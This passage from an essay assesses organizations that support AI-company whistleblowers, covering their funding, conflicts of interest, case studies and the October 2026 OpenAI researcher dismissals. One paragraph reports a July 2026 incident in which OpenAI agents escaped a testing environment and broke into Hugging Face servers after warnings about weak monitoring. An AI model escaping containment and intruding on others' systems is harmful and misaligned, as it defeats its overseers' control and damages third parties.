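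Haugen did much of the rest herself. She had collected the evidence before she had these lawyers, and Tye said she arrived as one of the world's experts on social media algorithms. At first she wanted to stay anonymous. Tye told her this was reasonable, but that she would have to give up anonymity to have a public voice on policy, and she chose to be named. The *Journal*'s reporters turned the files into news stories.

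Tye said that federal law and Haugen's confidentiality agreement allowed her to communicate with the SEC and Congress. That permission doesn't cover giving documents to a newspaper, even after an SEC filing. Facebook had taken no legal action against her by the time of the interview, but that was the company's choice, and an AI lab could choose differently.

### Peiter Zatko and the missing AI client

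Peiter Zatko, Twitter's former head of security, went to Whistleblower Aid with concerns about the company's security and privacy failures. According to AIWI, Whistleblower Aid and its co-counsel, the law firm Katz Banks Kumin, submitted disclosures to the SEC, the Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission and key congressional committees, and the case drew worldwide press coverage.

Zatko's case is arguably closer than Haugen's to one an AI safety researcher might bring, because it concerned technical failures that outsiders would struggle to assess. Whistleblower Aid has agreed to bring in AIWI's experts on AI cases, which should help it assess such failures.

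As of early December 2026, though, no Whistleblower Aid client was publicly known to have come from a frontier AI company with a concern about its models. Facebook's parent, Meta, develops such models, but Haugen's disclosures were about social media. Clients from AI companies could be unknown to the public because of privilege and anonymity, so the lack of names is only weak evidence that there are none.

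### Who pays Whistleblower Aid

Haugen's case had cost well over $250,000 by October 2021. Tye told The Markup that the organization had spent most of this before anyone knew there was a Facebook whistleblower, so it couldn't tell donors what it needed the money for. It started an online fundraiser once the case was public.

Funding is still a problem for Whistleblower Aid, which took in about $1.36 million in 2024 and spent about $2.14 million. Its income that year would have paid for about five cases on the scale of Haugen's if it had spent the money on nothing else.

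Whistleblower Aid depends on donors, so it may not serve only its clients' interests. The Omidyar Network, the investment firm of eBay's founder Pierre Omidyar, gave it $150,000 in 2020, before Haugen called. The grant therefore can't have been a payment for her case, but a donor with strong views about technology companies could still influence which cases a nonprofit looks for. Whistleblower Aid describes itself in *Our Services* as non-ideological and non-partisan. It says it must act in each client's best interests, and promises never to publicize what a client has told it if she decides not to go ahead.

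Whistleblower Aid has a more direct interest in its share of clients' SEC awards. AIWI calls the share small but gives no percentage. If it were 5 percent and a disclosure led to a $20 million penalty, the whistleblower's award would normally be $2 million to $6 million, and Whistleblower Aid would get $100,000 to $300,000, a large sum for an organization of its size. It therefore has some financial reason to prefer the SEC to an official who pays no awards. Tye's two reasons for sending Haugen to the SEC seem good regardless, and a lawyer's duty to the client limits how far a fee may shape the advice. Still, a client could reasonably ask what the percentage is and whether she would get the same advice without it.

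### The Signals Network

The Signals Network, based in San Francisco, focuses more on the whistleblower's life outside the legal case. Gilles Raymond, a French technology entrepreneur, founded it in 2017 with a group of journalists, lawyers and whistleblowers. Its executive director, Delphine Halgand-Mishra, came from Reporters Without Borders. According to AIWI's Contact Hub, The Signals Network handles about 40 cases in a year, a third of them in technology.

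It has its own lawyers and helps clients find others. It also arranges counseling, digital and physical security, temporary safe housing and career advice. Its Whistleblower Protection Fund can pay for lawyers, relocation and living expenses. AIWI says that the fund works best for costs the person has not yet incurred and that applications take one or two days, which would suit someone who has just lost her salary. But the fund doesn't cover long-term living expenses, and retaliation cases can last for years.

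The Signals Network has supported Mark MacGann, the former Uber executive who leaked the Uber Files. When a European Parliament committee invited him to testify in 2022, it planned to put him on the same panel as an Uber representative. The Signals Network objected in writing, citing the EU's whistleblower directive, and the format changed. Its other clients include Anika Collier Navaroli, who testified to Congress about Twitter, and Daniel Motaung, who told *TIME* about conditions for Facebook content moderators in Kenya.

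The organization, whose funders include the MacArthur Foundation, also works directly with newsrooms. It coordinated a consortium of more than 25 journalists who investigated educational apps that tracked children, and handled logistics for media partners reporting on Huawei. These relationships could help a whistleblower find reporters who know how to protect a source. They also give the organization an interest in publishing stories, even when a client might be safer if hers were never published. The organization partly addresses this conflict by including advice about the risks of speaking to the press in its legal help, according to a service list reproduced by Granted AI, a grants database.

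The Signals Network's publicly known work on AI consists mostly of advocacy and guidance. After the 2023 upheaval in OpenAI's leadership, its *Our thoughts on the OpenAI palace intrigue* (2023) argued that the public would need whistleblowers in order to learn what was happening inside AI companies. When OpenAI employees complained to the SEC the following year, its legal director, Jennifer Gibson, now at Psst.org, condemned the company's agreements in the newsletter *OpenAI whistleblowers’ complaint to the SEC & our new Chief of Staff* (2024). The newsletter doesn't say that the organization represented the employees. It mentions a panel on supporting AI insiders at a conference for investigative journalists, and a series of whistleblowing guides for tech workers. Like Whistleblower Aid, The Signals Network has no publicly known client from a frontier AI company.

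### LASST's legal defense fund

LASST is the most specialized of the three. Tyler Whitmer, a commercial litigator with more than 15 years' experience, founded it in 2024 to use the courts and public advocacy against catastrophic risks, mainly from AI and biotechnology. Its AI Safety Whistleblower Legal Defense Fund prioritizes cases about frontier AI, according to Civic Tech Field Guide's *AI Safety Whistleblower Legal Defense Fund*.

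AIWI's *LASST* sets out the terms. Current and former employees, contractors and other insiders can apply, as long as the legal issues and expenses are in the United States. They don't have to show financial need. People who support a whistleblower, such as relatives or journalists, can apply too, but the fund does consider their need. It pays for:

- legal advice before and after a disclosure, including on how to go public;
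- defense against retaliation, and lawsuits over it;
- responses to subpoenas;
- court fees, and technical experts whose work relates to the legal case.

The fund prefers to pay costs after the person has incurred them, though it can make exceptions. It supports only lawful, good-faith whistleblowing and excludes anyone who obtained information by hacking or other illegal means.

Grants matter most when a case is unlikely to produce any money. Suppose the engineer still has her job and wants to warn the state attorney general about the bioweapon tests. She has lost no wages, so she has no damages to claim, and if no investor was misled there will be no SEC award. A lawyer working for a share of the proceeds would then earn nothing. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* notes that the proposed federal act offers no monetary awards, so it wouldn't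 change this. The fund could pay for her lawyer and for a biosecurity expert to examine the tests under the lawyer's direction.

Someone who also needs money for rent or counseling would have to combine funds. AIWI suggests approaching one organization first and letting it coordinate with the others, so fewer people know about the case. The employee would also need to check that LASST's fund is still open, because Civic Tech Field Guide marked it inactive in April 2026 while AIWI lists it as available.

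There is little doubt that LASST is independent of the AI companies. Its founder, Whitmer, is one of the lawyers behind Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), in which four nonprofits are suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Longterm Wiki records a $150,000 grant to LASST from Jaan Tallinn in 2025, including matching funds. Tallinn led an early investment round in Anthropic, but this evidently didn't deter Whitmer from helping to sue the company.

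The lawsuit creates a different difficulty because the defendants employ many of the people the fund exists to help. An employee's information might help the plaintiffs even if she would be better off keeping quiet, and her employer could portray her as helping its opponents. LASST's attorneys offer privileged advice, and lawyers generally may not use a client's confidences against her. Professional rules also restrict what a lawyer suing a company may discuss with some of its current employees. An engineer at one of the five companies might therefore do better to have an unconnected lawyer approach the fund for her. LASST asks people who already have a lawyer to apply through that lawyer.

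## What evidence is there that this support works?

Suppose the engineer who worries about her lab's bioweapon tests asks a question through Third Opinion, learns that the tests are better than she thought, and goes back to work. The service has helped her, but nobody outside will hear about it.

Success could mean that a company fixed a problem, someone prevented a harm, a whistleblower kept her career, or a legislature changed the law. These goals can conflict. For example, a lawyer who persuades a client to stay silent may save the client's job but leave the danger in place.

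Most of the evidence on how well all of these organizations work is unavailable because their support is confidential. Lawyers can't publish what clients tell them, AIWI deletes its conversations, and anonymous users are hard to follow up with. Failures are also hard to detect, since someone who got poor advice and then signed a settlement with an NDA can't easily complain in public.

Psst.org received roughly 100 requests in its first year, and The Signals Network handles about 40 cases a year. These figures show that people want help, but not how many of those people kept their jobs or how many companies changed anything.

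### AIWI's 22 cases

AIWI searched for all known whistleblowing cases at leading AI and technology companies so that insiders could see what has happened to others. It found more than 70 and had published 22 by March 2026, choosing those about AI safety or the frontier AI companies. Six of the 22 involve named people. AIWI worked from public sources and invited the whistleblowers to review the write-ups, but didn't ask the companies for their side.

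| Insider | Known legal support | What followed for the company or the law | What followed for the insider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo, OpenAI | Yes | Scrutiny of exit contracts, and possible influence on SB 53 | Left, with about 85 percent of his family's net worth at risk |
| Frances Haugen, Facebook | Yes | Influence on EU and UK online safety laws | Had left before going public |
| Lukasz Krupski, Tesla | Yes | Contributed to a recall of 2 million vehicles | Won two legal cases but remains unemployed |
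| Jack Poulson, Google | Not known | Google ended work on a censored search engine for China | Resigned |
| Timnit Gebru, Google | Not known | Google restructured its AI ethics work | Google pushed her out |
| Shane Jones, Microsoft | Not known | Microsoft updated the safety features of an image generator | Still works at Microsoft |

All six had some public support, such as press coverage, petitions or protests by colleagues. AIWI thinks the count of three with legal support is probably too low, because people don't always mention their lawyers.

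Both of the cases that AIWI links to new laws involved people with known legal support. This is only weak evidence that the support helped, because three of the six people had it, and two cases picked at random would both come from that group one time in five (3/6 × 2/5). Cases that are heading for a legislature also attract lawyers, so the prospect of legislation could have led to the legal support rather than the other way around.

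The legal effects are uncertain. AIWI credits Haugen with significantly influencing the introduction of the EU's Digital Services Act and the UK's Online Safety Act. But the European Commission had proposed its act in December 2020, and the British government published a draft bill in May 2021, months before she went public. She may well still have influenced the final texts. In its announcement of the collection, AIWI acknowledges that the direct link to policy in Kokotajlo's case is unknown.

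AIWI also reports that all six cases affected the company. This is almost true by definition, because AIWI counts added public scrutiny as an effect, and a case that drew no scrutiny would probably not be in the collection.

The remaining cases come from AIWI's *Anonymous Sources*, which covers March 2025 to February 2026. Some had large effects. After an anonymous Meta employee revealed a policy that let chatbots have "sensual" conversations with children, Meta revised the policy and 44 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies. In another, eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing said the company had cut safety evaluations from months to days. The nonprofit evaluator METR corroborated their account.

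But some of the sixteen aren't whistleblower cases in the ordinary sense. The sources for a story about Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon included senior government officials, and nonprofit leaders openly described the subpoenas that OpenAI had sent them. The entries don't record whether any of the insiders had a lawyer or a support organization, so they can't show whether support made a difference. They do show that anonymous disclosures to the press can lead companies and governments to act, including disclosures that US whistleblower law mostly doesn't protect.

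### Thirty earlier whistleblowers

Beri and Baker (2026) studied a broader sample in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*. They drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, a US support organization. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries, most commonly intelligence and energy. For each case, they spent 90 to 180 minutes filling in 58 fields from interviews, news reports and academic work.

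Many of the results are ranges because some facts were unavailable. The low end is the result if none of the unclear cases had the feature, and the high end is the result if all of them did.

| Outcome | Share of the 30 |
|---|---|
| Any retaliation | 57–67% |
| Harassment | 27–37% |
| Unjust dismissal | 20–30% |
| Death threats | 13–23% |
| Harm to career | 43–57% |
| Little or no effect on career | 23–40% |
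| Benefit to career | 17–30% |

These sobering numbers aren't an estimate of an AI lab employee's odds. As Beri and Baker point out, their lists contain only famous cases in which the person succeeded in reporting something. The lists would omit someone whose manager quietly fixed the problem or whose employer fired her before anyone noticed.

How common anonymity appears to be depends heavily on which cases are chosen. Only four of the 30 people sought it, compared with 16 of AIWI's 22 cases. Neither figure measures how often whistleblowers in general stay anonymous, because AIWI deliberately collected anonymous press reports, while lists of notable whistleblowers tend to favor people who are publicly named.

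Neither collection has a comparison group. To learn whether support reduces retaliation, researchers would need to compare similar whistleblowers with and without it, and they would need far more of them. Even if support had a large benefit, such as cutting the retaliation rate from 60 percent to 40 percent, a study would need roughly 100 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting it. With that many people, the results could still mislead, because those in the most danger might be the most likely to seek help, which would make good support look useless or harmful.

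Beri and Baker recommend that a government whistleblower office for AI include a body that advises people before they report. Their reasons are plausible. Whistleblowers are often under severe stress, which seems to affect their decisions, and an employee may struggle to tell whether an unreleased model breaks the rules. These are reasons to think employees need advice, but Beri and Baker don't show that people who received it did better.

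### Getting companies to publish their policies

AIWI also tries to improve companies' internal reporting channels. In July 2025 it launched a campaign, backed by whistleblowing groups and academics, that asked AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies and, ideally, data on how well their reporting systems work. Of the six companies it targeted, only OpenAI had published a policy, and it did so only after the outcry over its exit contracts.

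One AI company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter. According to AIWI, the AI policy newsletter Transformer reported this in December 2025 without naming the company. Anthropic was about to release its own policy at the time.

OpenAI updated its policy the following month. The new version fully or partly addressed eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations, according to The Information, as quoted in AIWI's *Press Coverage and Media Appearances*. The new policy makes clear that the compliance team handles reports, sets out country-specific protections for employees, and links to the California attorney general's whistleblowing hotline.

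This is probably the clearest sign that any of these organizations has changed how a frontier AI company treats whistleblowers. Still, "fully or partly" could describe eight small improvements. OpenAI also had another strong reason to revise its policy, because SB 53's rules on internal channels took effect that January.

There is a good case for working on internal channels, because a manager can order a better test the same week, no confidential information leaves the company, and most people try this route first. Half of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample made their first report internally. Four of AIWI's six named insiders did too, according to its case pages, although its announcement says all six did.

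A 2026 incident involving OpenAI shows the limits of this support. In July, a swarm of the company's agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub for sharing AI models. Twenty House Democrats later wrote, citing *The New York Times*, that two OpenAI employees had warned executives months earlier that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models in testing. According to Constantin, the lawmakers said executives had replied that the tests needed to move fast so that the models could ship on time. A better reporting policy wouldn't have helped much, since the warning had already reached people who could act on it.

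Employees may also distrust an official channel or not know how it works. One insider told AIWI that even asking about the company's procedures felt uncomfortable. An outside adviser can at least explain a published policy without alerting the employer.

### The October 2026 dismissals

The advice to see a lawyer before making a disclosure is hard to apply to the case of Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, whose dismissal by OpenAI became public on October 1, 2026. The three say they were doing their jobs and never shared anything confidential without permission, so by their account there was no obvious point at which to seek whistleblower advice.

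OpenAI fired three safety researchers and said an investigation had found that they violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, but it didn't say publicly what they had shared.

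The researchers' own letter, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, describes three rather different situations:

- Korbak, METR's contact for the Hugging Face investigation, says he tried to follow policies that OpenAI was still writing as the work went on.
- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems' reasoning readable to humans. He says that board members and senior executives knew about this work, that he checked in with his managers, and that he removed sensitive details before sharing material.
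- Wang had been given access to an executive's email for recruiting. She says she asked the IT department to remove it, which it failed to do, and that when she later opened a sensitive email by accident she told the executive within minutes.

They also deny leaking information to the press about new AI designs that would be harder to monitor. Korbak says OpenAI gave him its reason only verbally, with no details.

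METR might have been able to clarify Korbak's case, since its staff presumably know what he told them, but it declined to comment to NPR. OpenAI could resolve part of the dispute by publishing the rules that applied at the time, which it calls clear but Korbak says were unfinished.

The support organizations responded publicly. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Alex Turner, Amber Scorah of Psst.org and Koch (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had just promised to work with independent evaluators. On September 12, Sam Altman had endorsed giving them "employee-like access." Later that month, two days before the dismissals, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed a voluntary White House accord that included a commitment to outside evaluation. The three writers argue that a company under voluntary oversight will share only what it wants to.

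The writers' general argument seems right whichever side is telling the truth. If OpenAI can dismiss an evaluator's main contact without explaining why, other employees will be more careful about what they tell evaluators. But a company can invite an auditor in and still reasonably limit what each employee may send. Their summary, that OpenAI reportedly fired people for allegedly sharing information with evaluators, fits Korbak much better than Wang, whose case was about an email.

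It isn't clear whether any support organization helped the three researchers. Their letter doesn't mention one or a lawyer, but they could have had confidential help. Scorah and Koch wrote a supportive article, but that doesn't mean Psst.org or AIWI represented the researchers.

On October 29 the House Democrats asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. They also asked what the three had shared, with whom, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns. Constantin reports that they gave the company until November 13 to answer. OpenAI has said that it agrees with the researchers' recommendations and remains committed to outside evaluators.

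### What a lawyer could have changed

A lawyer could probably have helped Korbak most by telling him to get his permissions in writing. Before the METR work began, he could have asked a manager to confirm by email what he was allowed to share, through which channels, and whom to ask when unsure. Balesni could have asked for similar written approval to talk with other companies. Wang's best evidence would be dated copies of her requests to IT, but she would need advice on how to keep them without taking company files.

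A lawyer could also have warned them about disappearing messages. There are innocent reasons to use this setting, but it deletes the messages that might have shown they shared nothing confidential.

None of this would have guaranteed the researchers' jobs, because US employers can generally dismiss people without proving misconduct, and written permission doesn't help if the company says someone went beyond it. But it would have given the researchers better evidence in a later dispute, and it might have led OpenAI to notice that its rules were unclear before it fired anyone.

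If Korbak had cleared every message to METR with a lawyer, the investigation would have been slower and perhaps less candid. The researchers asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups. That would do more good than sending every employee to a lawyer, because it would protect people who don't realize they are at risk.

### Is the support reaching people in time?

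The October dismissals suggest that many employees will contact a support organization too late. AIWI advises insiders to get legal and expert guidance before raising a concern, even internally. This makes sense for someone planning a disclosure, but few people would call a lawyer before telling their manager that a test looks weak.

Whistleblowers usually have some time to get advice before they report, though. At least two thirds of the people in Beri and Baker's sample first reported within a year of discovering the wrongdoing, but that could still leave weeks or months. Support can also help after a risky first step. Haugen had already copied thousands of files when she first spoke to Whistleblower Aid, and its lawyers still had time to plan how she would disclose them.

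Low awareness is harder to assess. Few AI lab employees seem to have used Psst.org in its first year, but the service was new. Beri and Baker note that even the SEC's whistleblower program started slowly, possibly because people hadn't heard of it. Webinars and published company policies may raise awareness. The publicity around the dismissals could send more people to support organizations or frighten them into silence.

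Another reason for doubt is that whistleblower lawyers rarely know much about AI. Whistleblower Aid's agreement to use AIWI's experts and LASST's grants for technical experts are both meant to fix this, but no publicly known case from a frontier AI company has tested either arrangement. This lack of expertise may matter less at a first consultation, which is mostly about contracts, devices and whom the client can safely tell, but it matters a lot when someone has to persuade a regulator that a test for bioweapon risk is inadequate.

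The most serious objection is that good advice can't stop a determined employer from retaliating. Krupski won both of his cases against Tesla, received about £10,000 and, according to AIWI, still can't find work. A similar award would be tiny next to the equity that an AI researcher might lose.

Anonymity offers some protection but is unreliable. In Beri and Baker's sample, two of the four people who sought anonymity later lost it. According to AIWI, a source said in February 2026 that OpenAI's security team had built a version of ChatGPT that compared news stories with internal messages and documents to find out who had access to leaked information. Advisers can help a client avoid obvious traces, such as a distinctive phrase from an internal memo, but they can't hide it when the client is one of only a few people who knew the information.

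Weak evidence is probably enough to justify a call from an individual employee, because the consultation is free and privileged and could prevent a mistake she can't undo. Donors deciding whether to fund more of this work should want better evidence. Support organizations could publish yearly totals showing how many clients contacted them before disclosing anything, how many later made a disclosure, and how many still had their jobs a year later. They would have to combine figures from several years or organizations to avoid identifying anyone, but AIWI already asks AI companies to publish similar data about their own whistleblowing systems.
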